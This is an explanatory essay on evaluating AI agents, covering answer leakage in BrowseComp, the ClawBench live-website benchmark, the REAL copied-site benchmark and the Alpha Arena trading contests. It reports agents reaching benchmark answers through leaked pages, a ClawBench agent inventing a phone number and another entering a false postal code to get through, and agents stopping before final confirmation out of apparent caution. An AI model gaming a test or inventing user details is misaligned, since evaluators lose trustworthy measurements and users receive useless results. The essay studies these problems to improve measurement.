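Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6, first published in February, reported two main BrowseComp scores, 83.97% for a single agent and 86.81% for a team in which one agent delegated the searching to others. In March, Anthropic corrected both scores after a better check of the logs turned up more answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways.

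For the team, the new check flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions. Anthropic added the leaks to its list of blocked pages and ran the 11 questions again. The team still solved 8 of them, and its score fell to 86.57%. For the single agent, the new check flagged 3 questions that the earlier check had missed. Anthropic marked these as wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score to 83.73%.

Rerunning is the fairer method, because an agent that found a leaked answer might also have solved the question properly. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's answers wrong, the score would have dropped to 85.9%. The 3 failures in the rerun are also not all due to the missing leaks, because an agent that solves about 87% of questions would fail one or two out of 11 by chance.

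The correction is small, but it covers only the cases the check found. Anthropic also rechecked only its best single-agent setting, so the other scores on its charts, including those for older models, may still include a few leaked answers.

### Blocking known sites and reading the logs

A tester can block the search tool from returning pages known to contain the answers, but copies keep appearing elsewhere. Some benchmark makers require people to register before downloading the questions, or include a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes copies easy to find and filter out. Han and colleagues found freely available copies of such datasets, and in some the uploader had removed the canary string.

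The list of blocked pages therefore has to grow, and scores from different dates may depend on different lists. The studies also change the web. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed, so nobody can now repeat their experiment under the same conditions. They warn that publishing an agent's search logs can spread the answers further.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks pages in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages, has a model read every log for signs of a leak, and has people check the flagged cases. Outsiders can't review logs this way for most commercial research agents, which return a summary and a list of pages but not the full search.

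A reviewer has to read the pages, not just their addresses. Wang and colleagues found that when search results included a link to a benchmark, scores were higher on four of the six tests but lower on the other two. Accuracy rose sharply only after the agent opened a page with the answer. On MedQA, it went from 8% just before opening such a page to 90% just after.

### Filtering pages by date

BrowseComp's answers are older than the test, so an agent should be able to find them on pages published before the test's release. Han and colleagues applied a date filter to their three tests, allowing only pages dated at least one day before each test came out. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that newer pages had helped. But the filter relied on the dates websites attach to their pages, and it could let through undated pages.

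*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested such filters using forecasting questions about events that had already happened, limiting each search to pages from before the event. With Google's date filter, at least one retrieved page contained important later information for 71% of the 393 questions, and at least one gave the answer directly for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

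The leaks made a model look far better at forecasting than it was. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), is better when lower. The model scored 0.10 with pages that leaked strongly and 0.24 with clean pages, which is hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

A page can keep its original date after someone has updated the text, and some dates are wrong. An old article may also have a sidebar linking to recent stories, and sometimes what a page leaves out reveals the answer. The problem was worst for cutoff dates in 2021 and 2022, since older pages have had more time to change.

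Testers can check the text of a search result as well as its date. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) has a language model read every result dated before the cutoff and look for descriptions of later events. For BrowseComp, the model would look for the test questions instead. But even a perfect filter can't bring back pages that have since disappeared.

### Rerunning an older agent

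The rerun in the invented example needs an unchanged agent, and a model's name alone does not guarantee one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that resellers may offer a compressed version of a model under the original name. A model downloaded and run on the tester's own machines is a safer control.

The older agent also has to be able to find the leaks. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face when they used those companies' own search tools. They suspect that the tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If the older agent's search tool has this limitation and the newer agent's doesn't, the older agent's score will stay flat while leaks raise the newer one's.

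Large gains are less vulnerable to this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher on BrowseComp than Claude Opus 4.5 while processing a similar average amount of text per question. Leaks could explain a gap that large only if they were far more common than Anthropic's check suggests.

### Writing fresh questions

*LiveBrowseComp* avoids old leaks by using 335 new questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The questions exclude major world events. Eleven models using the same scaffold and live search tool scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new questions do not seem inherently harder.

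The models' ranking also changed, with GLM 5.1 scoring 17 points above DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp but 4 points below it on the new questions. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the lower scores on the new questions mainly to models being unable to answer them from memory. Without any tools, one model solved 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts, while no model got above 2% on the new set. Leaked answers on the web could also have raised the BrowseComp scores, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

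The new set is also available on Hugging Face, and later models may learn its facts in training. A tester who writes a new set every few months has to run the older agents on each one. Otherwise, a change in score could come from the questions rather than the agents.

### Freezing the pages

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The team gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question and its answer, and asked it to find supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and filling gaps. To make the search harder, the team added pages that came up in Google searches for parts of each question but did not support the answer. The final test kept 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions.

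Since every agent searches the same documents, a tester can change only the search tool. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of five models answered correctly with BM25, which matches keywords, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings.

| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
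| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

The better search tool added 10 to 21 points and reversed the ranking of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On the live web, companies often test their agents with their own search tools, so a difference between two scores may come from the tool rather than the model. When GPT-4.1 received all the supporting documents at once, it answered 93.5% of the questions, so most of its failures came from not finding the evidence.

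A fixed collection also lets researchers attribute small gains to the agent, because no new web page can have caused them. *CAFE* (2026) used BrowseComp-Plus to compare training methods for a small model and measured a rise from 4.4% to 7.7%.

But the frozen test no longer measures how well an agent uses the open web, because the agent doesn't have to cope with sites that block it, pages that change or a search engine that gets worse. The selection also removed some awkward cases, including 137 questions with at least one page that the team could not download. In the main experiments, agents saw only the beginnings of five documents per search. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer appeared only later in the documents that contained it. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

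The collection is also tiny compared with the web, and almost everything in it relates to one of the questions. As a check, Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million other pages. With search by meaning, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They concluded that the smaller collection was good enough for comparing systems, but they ran this check with only two weak agents. *CORE* (2026) has since used a version of the questions with 553 million documents from a collection that other researchers built for a different purpose.

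Even though the pages are fixed, a newer model may score higher on BrowseComp-Plus without being better at searching, because it may have read the supporting pages or the answers during training. A tester can look for signs of this by asking the questions with no tools, but can't simply subtract that score from the score with search. When *LiveBrowseComp* removed all the supporting documents from the collection and let six models search what was left, they solved an average of 6.2% of the questions within four attempts. The same models had solved 26.1% with no search.

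## ClawBench: real websites with the final order blocked

The tasks in WebVoyager and BrowseComp only require an agent to find information. People also want agents to buy things, book appointments and apply for jobs, but testing these tasks on real websites has side effects. If the agent presses "Place order", a shop starts preparing an unwanted order, but stopping the agent earlier leaves out the step where a mistake is hardest to undo.

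OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, published in January 2025, treats mistakes that are hard to reverse as a separate risk. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tried it on 100 sample tasks, and according to Sherwood News it made mistakes on 13 of them. Some were nuisances that a user could easily reverse. In more serious cases, Operator emailed the wrong person, removed email labels in bulk, set the wrong date for a medication reminder and ordered the wrong food.

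OpenAI reported that its safeguards, which include asking the user to confirm critical actions, cut the error rate by about 90%. That would leave roughly one error per 100 tasks, which is hard to measure with a test of this size because one error in 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 5%. The counts are also out of date, since OpenAI replaced Operator's model that May (OpenAI, 2025) and introduced a successor in July (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

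Testers can see some of these mistakes before they do harm. An email to the wrong person already contains the wrong address when the browser sends it, so a tester who intercepts it can see the mistake and block the email.

### How the block works

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, applied this idea to 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites. When a user presses a button such as "Place order", the browser sends the website's server a request containing the details. ClawBench lets the agent use the real site but stops that one request. In one task, the agent has to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle, with four one-hour slots for a meeting of five people:

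1. A person completes the task in a browser that records everything. The team identifies the request that would create the poll, and notes its address, its type and the fields it must contain.
2. The agent starts with a clean browser, a new email address and the personal details of an invented user called Alex Green. It has 30 minutes, and the run ends early if it does nothing for five.
3. The agent works on the live site, where it may have to register an account. Software checks every outgoing request against the pattern from the first step. When one matches, the software saves its contents and blocks it.
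4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as the judge. It compares the agent's log and the captured request with the person's, then passes or fails the run. The agent may take a different route if it reaches an equivalent result.

Zhang and colleagues checked the block on the human runs of all 153 tasks. It stopped every final request they had marked whenever the person reached it, and it never blocked ordinary browsing.

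For many purchases, however, ClawBench seems to have no such request to block. TIGER-AI-Lab's *ClawBench*, the project's code page, explains that tasks requiring a payment use a placeholder pattern that never matches anything. One of these tasks is to order a Pad Thai on Uber Eats with the note "no peanuts". The walk-through in NAIL Group's *ClawBench*, the software package for running the test, describes the software capturing this order before it reaches Uber Eats, but it also lists the placeholder as the task's pattern. The purchase probably fails only because the agent has a fake credit card, which should be declined according to the judge's instructions. If so, the shop may receive an attempted order.

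The totals also suggest that judging depends less on the block than the design implies. The software captured a request in 111 of the 1,224 agent runs, spread over 35 tasks, while the judge passed 215 runs. In at least 104 of the passes, the judge therefore had no captured request to compare and relied on the rest of the log. Some of these runs may have stopped at a phone verification step, which the rules allow.

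### What happens before and after the last request

An agent can change things on a website before the final step, so Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 other requests that could have sent data to a server. Almost all were for advertising, tracking, security checks or loading content. Only 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and the team found no irreversible action when they read these. But agents register accounts during the runs, and those accounts can stay on the sites afterwards.

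The team left out tasks that they could not make safe by blocking a single request. These include real payments without a safe stopping point, uncontrolled changes to account settings and chains of irreversible steps. For example, if a task is to book a hotel and then email the confirmation number to a friend, blocking the booking leaves no confirmation number to send. The team also excluded sites that require a government ID or a code sent by phone.

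The test also can't include anything that happens after submission. In the restaurant example, another diner might take the 8:15 table just before the agent confirms. The real site would report this, and a good agent would pick another time. In ClawBench, the run ends at the blocked request, so the agent never has to deal with a lost table, a declined card, a reply from the restaurant or a refund. A pass means the agent prepared the right request, but the site might still have rejected it.

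But blocking the final order makes repeated trials much less harmful. Comparing two booking agents took about 160 attempts in the earlier calculation, and with a working block, none of those attempts would take a table from other diners. Repeated traffic from one tester may still trigger a website's bot defences.

### How well the judge agrees with people

People also graded all the runs of two models. They agreed with the judge on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The 85.0% is much worse than it looks because GPT-5.4 failed nearly every task.

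| | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the judge | 51 | 10 |
| Passed by people | 53 | 13 |
| Runs on which they disagreed | 10 | 23 |
| Runs that both passed (implied) | 47 | 0 |

If the judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs, people passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, then they agreed only on failures. Two raters who picked 10 and 13 successes at random would agree on about 86% of the runs, slightly more than the judge and the people did. The published percentages may contain an error, such as verdicts matched to the wrong tasks. If they are correct, the judge passed nearly as many of GPT-5.4's runs as people did, but none of the same ones.

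The agreement between Sonnet and the human judges is real for Sonnet's runs. Sonnet passed two fewer of its own runs than people did, so there is no sign that it favoured itself.

The judge can also be lenient about details. In a task on the Make-A-Wish charity's website, Sonnet invented a phone number for Alex Green and still passed. Qwen 3.5 had to get car insurance quotes from a US company for Alex, who lives in Toronto. When the site rejected the Canadian postal code, Qwen entered one from New York and also passed, although the quotes would be useless to Alex.

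### The scores and the scaffold

All eight models in the original study used the same scaffold, OpenClaw. By late May 2026, the project had also published results on the same 153 tasks using another scaffold, Hermes. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1 | – |
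| GLM-5 | 24.2 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3 | – |

Sonnet gained almost 24 points, more than three times its lead over Qwen. The scaffold is the most likely reason, but changes to the websites could account for part of the gain, because the two sets of runs took place at different times. Neither source gives the dates. GPT-5.4's first score is a poor measure of the model's ability, because with OpenClaw it stopped on its own before finishing the task in 85 of the 153 runs, and its median run contained only four browser actions.

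The Hermes results also show that agents can solve some tasks that had seemed too hard. The eight original models all failed the same 68 tasks, and at least one of them solved each of the other 85. Opus 4.6 passed 94, so it must have solved at least 9 of the 68.

A second version of the benchmark has 130 new tasks and a stricter procedure. The agent's request must match the recorded pattern before a model judges whether its contents fulfil the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 sent a matching request in 54.6% of tasks. Its score was 44.6% when the judge accepted unclear cases and 24.6% when it rejected them. GLM-5.1 sent a matching request in 48.5% of tasks with Hermes and in none with OpenClaw, probably because something in the OpenClaw set-up was broken.

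TIGER-AI-Lab reports that two independent runs of the same model on the new tasks gave scores within 2 points of each other. Its example for others to reproduce is a run in which a weak model passed 3 of 129 tasks. On the lenient score, a rerun with one to five passes would fall within 2 points of that result. A tester cannot learn from this how much the score of a model that passes half the tasks would vary between runs.

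### Why agents stop at the final confirmation

For six of the eight original models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation page but never submitted anything. Zhang and colleagues closely read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs. In 7 of them, the agent completed the earlier steps but stopped just before the end. Anti-bot checks contributed to 8 of the failures, and trouble logging in or signing up contributed to 5.

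Caution may explain some of the early stops. OpenAI built Operator to ask its user before critical actions, and other companies may train their models to hesitate before similar actions. The ClawBench instructions say the agent has full permission and should not ask for confirmation, so an agent that asks anyway fails. A user might prefer that agent to one that orders the wrong thing without asking.

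The test software may have caused other failures. Zhang and colleagues' main example is a purchase on Soko Glam, a skincare shop. Sonnet put the two required products in the cart, opened the checkout page and was typing the street address when the log ended. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure to commit to the purchase, but the run lasted only 173 seconds, too short for either time limit to have ended it. The checkout page had sent a preliminary request with the address, city and phone number still empty, and this request had triggered the check meant for the final request. According to TIGER-AI-Lab, the software shuts down the agent once it captures a request, so the test may have cut Sonnet off in the middle of the address. The human runs had produced no such false alarm, but agents fill in pages differently from people.

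### Is Sonnet's 7-point lead real?

Sonnet passed 51 of 153 tasks with OpenClaw and Qwen passed 40, a difference of 7.2 points. Each model tried each task once. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.333 × 0.667/153 + 0.261 × 0.739/153) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 points. The lead is only 1.4 standard errors, and the 95% range for the true difference runs from Qwen being 3 points better to Sonnet being 17 points better.

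This calculation ignores the fact that both models tried the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every agent, and a paired analysis removes that shared difficulty by looking only at the tasks that one model solved and the other did not. If Sonnet alone solved b tasks and Qwen alone solved c, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

From the totals, b − c is 11, but b + c is unknown. The table shows four possible values of b + c. Its last column gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of the b + c tasks were equally likely to go to either model.

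| Both solved | Only Sonnet | Only Qwen | Standard error | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 0 | 2.1 points | 0.001 |
| 33 | 18 | 7 | 3.2 points | 0.04 |
| 25 | 26 | 15 | 4.1 points | 0.1 |
| 13 | 38 | 27 | 5.2 points | 0.2 |

In the last row, the two models succeed on about as many of the same tasks as expected by chance, so pairing brings no benefit. The lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the models had different outcomes on 25 tasks or fewer. The study reports only the totals, but the team has released the logs, so others could count those tasks.

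Even with a favourable split, pairing by task removes drift only if both models tried each task at about the same time. A tester can ensure this by running the two models back to back on each task and varying which goes first. The judge's mistakes are also a problem, since it disagreed with people on 10 of Sonnet's runs and only 11 tasks separate the two models.

A larger benchmark would help most. To detect a true difference of 7.2 points 80% of the time, it would need about 630 tasks without pairing, or about 400 with pairing if the models disagreed as often as in the third row. Repeating the existing tasks would reduce the noise between runs, but one pass with Sonnet cost about $1,150, or $7.51 per task, so ten would cost about $11,500.

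### REAL: placing the order on a copied website

A tester can also let the agent place the order on a copy of the website. For *REAL* (2025), Garg, Caples and colleagues built copies of 11 well-known sites, including Airbnb, Amazon, Uber and the restaurant booking site OpenTable. The products, prices, messages and dates on the copies never change. The agent is already logged in, and there are no CAPTCHAs. The ClawBench study mistakenly describes REAL as a test on live websites.

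Each copy stores its state in the agent's own browser. When the agent books a table, the booking appears in that stored data, and the tester can erase it by opening a special page. For tasks that change something, a program finds the differences between the data before and after the run and checks them against a list of required changes. A model judges the tasks that ask for information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, completed 41% of the 112 tasks.

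In REAL, the order goes through, so the agent can continue afterwards. One task is to book a stay in London at a place the user has visited before, then message the landlord about the booking and mention the earlier visit. ClawBench would have to exclude this task because it chains two irreversible steps. REAL's testers can also switch on problems, such as slow pages or a failure to find a driver, and give every agent the same one.

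| | ClawBench | REAL |
|---|---|---|
| Final click | Software blocks the request, if it has a working pattern | The copy accepts the order |
| Later steps | The run ends | The agent can continue |
| Logins and bot checks | As on the real site | None |
| Range | 144 websites | 11 copies |
| Repeating a trial | The site may have changed | Identical starting state |
| Grading of actions | A model compares logs | A program checks stored data |
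| Effects on outsiders | Accounts, traffic, perhaps failed payments | None |

The copies leave out much of what stopped agents in ClawBench. The 26 failed Sonnet runs received 29 labels for what went wrong, and 13 of those were for bot checks or trouble logging in or signing up, neither of which exists in REAL. An agent that does well on the copies could still fail on many real shops before reaching the checkout. The landlord in the London task also doesn't write back as a real one might, because the copy only includes responses its designers built.

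A tester could combine the two methods by giving an agent the same booking task on OpenTable, with the last request blocked, and on REAL's copy of the site. If the agent succeeds far more often on the copy, the logs from the real site should show whether logins, bot checks or the page itself caused the difference. Only the copy would show what the agent does after the booking goes through.

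## Alpha Arena: trading real money on a market that happens once

In Alpha Arena, a trading contest run by the start-up Nof1, agents place real orders and gain or lose real money, whereas ClawBench tries to stop an agent just before its order goes through. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with $12,231, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last with $4,126.

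All six models traded on the same prices over the same period. Testing agents at the same time was also the best protection against drift in the earlier website examples. A week before the end, DeepSeek led with more than $22,000, but nobody can rerun the same market to see which model would usually win.

### How the models traded

The models traded perpetual futures, contracts for betting that a coin's price will rise (a long position) or fall (a short position). Traders can use leverage, putting up only a fraction of the value they bet on. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model could trade six coins, including bitcoin and ether, on the Hyperliquid exchange.

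Every two or three minutes, each model received a prompt with recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account. It could then open, hold or close a position. For each new position, it chose the size, the leverage and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. The models had no news, no web search and no record of their earlier reasoning. They all received the same instructions and market data, but Nof1 turned on extended reasoning for every model except Qwen3 Max, the eventual winner.

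One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades shows how much leverage magnifies small price changes. On 19 October, Claude put up about $3,350 to buy $67,000 worth of bitcoin at $108,026 per coin. It kept the position through 443 consecutive prompts, until the price reached Claude's target of $111,000 almost 16 hours later. Bitcoin had risen by less than 3%, but Claude made about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of its account. If the price had fallen by 1.5% to Claude's stop-loss, Claude would have lost about 10% of its account.

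News reports give the starting date as 17 or 18 October. A counter in the published prompts puts the start at about 6:10 p.m. on 17 October in New York, when it was already the 18th in Beijing. Nof1 had scheduled the end for 5 p.m. New York time on 3 November.

### The closing date picked the winner

The table shows each account's value in dollars. The early standings come from Protos' *DeepSeek outperforms Grok, Claude in AI crypto trading contest*, and the 27 October standings come from ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. The final result has two versions. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared the one in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, and the other is calculated from the gains and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*.

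| Model | After 3 days | 27 October | Close (founder) | Close (Protos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | not given | 18,014 | 12,231 | 12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14,200 | 22,031 | 10,489 | 10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12,490 | 12,122 | 5,799 | 6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6,700 | 4,077 | 5,445 | 4,329 |
| Grok 4 | 13,800 | 10,911 | 4,208 | 5,469 |
| GPT-5 | 7,200 | 3,845 | 4,126 | 3,733 |

If the contest had ended on 27 October, DeepSeek would have won with a gain of 120%, and four of the six models would have made money. A week later, DeepSeek had lost more than half its balance, and only two models were still in profit. Some parts of the ranking were steadier, as GPT-5 and Gemini had lost more than a quarter of their money within three days and never recovered.

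Even the final ranking differs between the two lists, with Grok and Gemini swapping places. Neither outlet explains the difference. The lists may come from slightly different moments, after Qwen and DeepSeek had closed their positions but while the other four account values were still changing with the market.

Nof1 announced the closing time in advance, so it could not choose a flattering one afterwards. That makes the contest fair, but the result still depends heavily on what the market did in the final week.

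### Why a shared market doesn't cancel out

In the earlier examples, a slow week on a website lowered both agents' scores and dropped out of the difference between them. A market move drops out only if both agents have bet in the same direction and by the same amount. Let m be the market's return, and let β be an agent's exposure, meaning the value of its bets as a multiple of its account, with a minus sign if it bets on a fall. If the exposures stay constant, the difference between the returns of agents A and B is

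(β_A − β_B)m + e_A − e_B

Here e is what each agent gained or lost through its choice of coins and its timing, including luck.

Just before Claude's bitcoin trade closed, its three open positions were worth about 7.4 times its account. Suppose another agent has bet twice the value of its account on prices falling. If all prices rise by 1%, Claude gains 7.4% and the other agent loses 2%, so Claude pulls ahead by 9.4 percentage points. If prices fall by 1%, Claude drops behind by the same amount. A single move like this is weak evidence of which agent trades better.

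Something like this may have happened in the last week of the contest. Nof1 found that Claude hardly ever bet on falling prices, while GPT-5, Gemini and Grok often did. The market turned down after 27 October, though the final lists disagree on some of the results. Claude lost between 43% and 52% of its balance, GPT-5 ended the week about where it had started, and Gemini gained anywhere from a little to a third. But Grok lost about 50% or 61%, so betting often on falls wasn't enough to protect an agent.

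Outsiders can check every trade in Hyperliquid's records, so a tester could estimate each agent's exposure and subtract the market's effect from its returns. But a full correction would also remove some of the skill the contest is meant to measure, because deciding how much to bet, and in which direction, is a large part of trading.

### How long a trading contest has to run

Traders often measure performance relative to risk with the Sharpe ratio. It is an account's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the account's returns. An account that beats the safe investment by an average of 20 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.

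To find out whether such a result could be luck, a tester can calculate a t-statistic, which is the average excess return divided by its standard error. If σ is the standard deviation of yearly returns and S is the true Sharpe ratio, the average excess return is Sσ. After T years its standard error is σ/√T, so the expected t-statistic is

t = Sσ / (σ/√T) = S√T

With a true Sharpe ratio of 1, this gives √(17/365), or about 0.2, after 17 days. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2, which takes four years to reach. Even then, the measured value would fall short about half the time. The last column of the table shows how long a contest must run for the measured value to have an 80% chance of passing the threshold.

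| True annual Sharpe ratio | Expected t after 17 days | Time until expected t is 2 | Time for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 16 years | 31 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3 months | 6 months |

These times are rough, because the formula treats returns on different days as independent and the agent's skill and risk as constant. Checking the account every minute instead of every day doesn't shorten the wait, since only the total time appears in the formula. Each model in Alpha Arena made roughly 10,000 decisions, but Claude made only 38 trades, so nearly all of its decisions must have been to hold or wait.

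Comparing two agents can take more or less time than judging one. Suppose agent A has a Sharpe ratio of 1, agent B has a ratio of 0, and both have volatility σ. If their returns have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 8(1 − ρ) years. That is 8 years if their returns are uncorrelated, 1.6 years if the correlation is 0.8, and 12 years if the agents tend to bet against each other and the correlation is −0.5. Running agents at the same time helps a lot when they trade alike, but it makes the comparison noisier when they take opposite sides.

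The models in a four-year contest would also be outdated before it ended. By the following spring, researchers were testing newer versions of several models from Alpha Arena's first season.

### Could random trading have done as well?

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated accounts that randomly traded the same coins as the models, with similar leverage and frequency. Around 27 October, by which time DeepSeek and Qwen had each roughly doubled their money at some point, about 10% of the random accounts did as well as the best model.

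Even this 10% overstates how impressive the leader was, because the leader was the best of the six models Nof1 entered. If each of six independent random accounts has a 10% chance of doing that well, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Ross found that none of the contest's final results stood out from random trading.

Other contests show the same pattern. The blog Flat Circle counted 11 market contests for AI models, according to a Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor (2026). At least one model made money in each contest, but the median model made money in only two.

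A tester could measure the effect of luck in a model's sampling by running many copies of each model at the same time. Nof1 ran one account per model. It reports that rankings varied between its trial runs before launch, and Protos mentions an earlier contest with $100 accounts that Grok won and DeepSeek lost. But those rounds also took place under different market conditions, so comparing them can't separate the effect of sampling luck from that of the market.

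Twenty copies of Qwen would show how it usually performs in a market that rises and then falls, as this one did, but not in a long decline or a calm year, because all the copies would trade on the same prices. In the variance formula for repeated runs, adding copies shrinks the noise term but not the week term. Anthropic later ran parallel versions of a small market among people in Project Deal, but a tester can't do that with the global bitcoin market. Copies could also be expensive, since the six accounts lost about $17,000 in total and ten copies of each model might lose $170,000 in a similar market.

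### Small changes to the prompt

While the contest was still running, Nof1 acknowledged the small sample, the short period, the lack of statistical rigour and possible bias from the prompt, and said that early successes might be luck.

The prompt had a large effect on the models' behavior during development. An early version listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt stated the order, and so misjudged where the market was heading. When Nof1 used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, some models became indecisive. Nof1 fixed both problems by changing the order and defining the terms.

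Nof1 also rewrote the prompt to change how the models traded. In early runs, the models made many quick trades for tiny gains, and fees wiped out the profits. Nof1 then required an exit plan for each position, encouraged fewer and larger bets, and introduced leverage. The final balances therefore reflect both the models and a trading style that Nof1 partly chose. A different prompt might have helped some models more than others, but a single season with one prompt can't show whether it would have.

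Some of the models' trading habits stayed the same across the trial runs even though their rankings changed. Qwen took the largest positions and reported the highest confidence, while GPT-5 reported the lowest. Gemini traded most often. A tester can observe habits like these hundreds of times in one season, but gets only one final balance per account.

### Season 1.5: four contests at once

Nof1 ran a second round, called season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of both rounds, describes four simultaneous contests with eight models. Each model had a separate $10,000 account in each contest, for a total of $320,000. They traded tokens that track the prices of US technology shares and the Nasdaq index, under four sets of rules:

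- a baseline with no extra restrictions
- "Monk Mode", with strict limits on losses
- "Situational Awareness", in which each model could see its rivals' balances and ranks
- "Max Leverage", with looser limits on borrowing

Only 6 of the 32 accounts made money, and the whole portfolio lost about a third of its value, or more than $100,000. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 34.6% gain in the contest where models could see their rivals. It gained 12.1% across its four accounts, so the other three gained about 4.6% on average.

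The four contests improve on a single prompt because they show whether a model does well only under one set of rules. But the 32 results are far from 32 independent trials, since all the accounts traded similar assets over the same two weeks. With one account per model in each contest, nobody can tell whether Grok did better because it could see its rivals or because that account was lucky. Running several copies of Grok in each contest would have separated these explanations, at least for those two weeks.

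Azhang told Bloomberg that the models traded in the second season much as they had in the first: Claude still mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini would also bet on falls and Qwen readily used high leverage. But Qwen had made only 43 trades in the whole first season, according to Sina, and it made 1,418 in the Situational Awareness contest alone. Grok made 158 in that contest under the same prompt. The new market or the new instructions could have caused Qwen's increase.

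Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to give the agents web search and more time to think, run the contest for longer, and compare the agents with simple strategies such as buying and holding. A buy-and-hold account would be especially useful because it would show how much a trader could have gained or lost without trading after the first day.

### What real money adds to the test

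Many trading tests use paper trading, in which software records imaginary trades at real prices. This avoids losing money, but real trades differ from imaginary ones in several ways.

Real traders pay fees, and with leverage these can be large compared with the account. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees during the first season, so without them its gain of $2,232 would have been roughly $3,900. Gemini paid $1,331 on 238 trades. In a paper-trading test, researchers can subtract an assumed fee, but they have to guess the price at which each order would have gone through.

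A large order also moves the price against the trader, because it uses up the best offers first and the rest is filled at worse prices. This probably mattered little for $10,000 accounts in a market as big as bitcoin's, but a fund that gave the same agent $100 million could get a much worse result.

An agent may be trading against someone who knows more than it does, and other traders can exploit it if they can predict its next move. During the contest, Nof1 publicly showed the models' prompts and answers, including the prices at which they planned to sell. When someone mentioned that traders could act ahead of the models, Azhang replied, "Dont front run the LLMs please". It is unknown whether anyone did. The publicity made the contest easy to check, but it may also have changed the market conditions the agents faced.

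Agents that do poorly in a public contest may still succeed elsewhere. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a hedge fund with private research and better execution. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk says that people whose agents make money will have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Measuring how an agent trades

Researchers have since built several live trading tests, including Agent Market Arena and AI-Trader. Yu, Li and You (2025) argue in *LiveTradeBench* for testing models in live markets because static tests leave out changing conditions and uncertainty. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) accept in *LIVEMACE* that profits in a live market are noisy, and also measure how the agents reach their decisions.

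Five models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares with simulated money from 13 April to 13 May 2026, making a decision every four hours. Each account carried its gains, losses and open positions forward and could not be reset. The models traded in a basic version and in four others, which added a large set of tools, a lasting memory, a set of trading rules, or a team of specialised agents.

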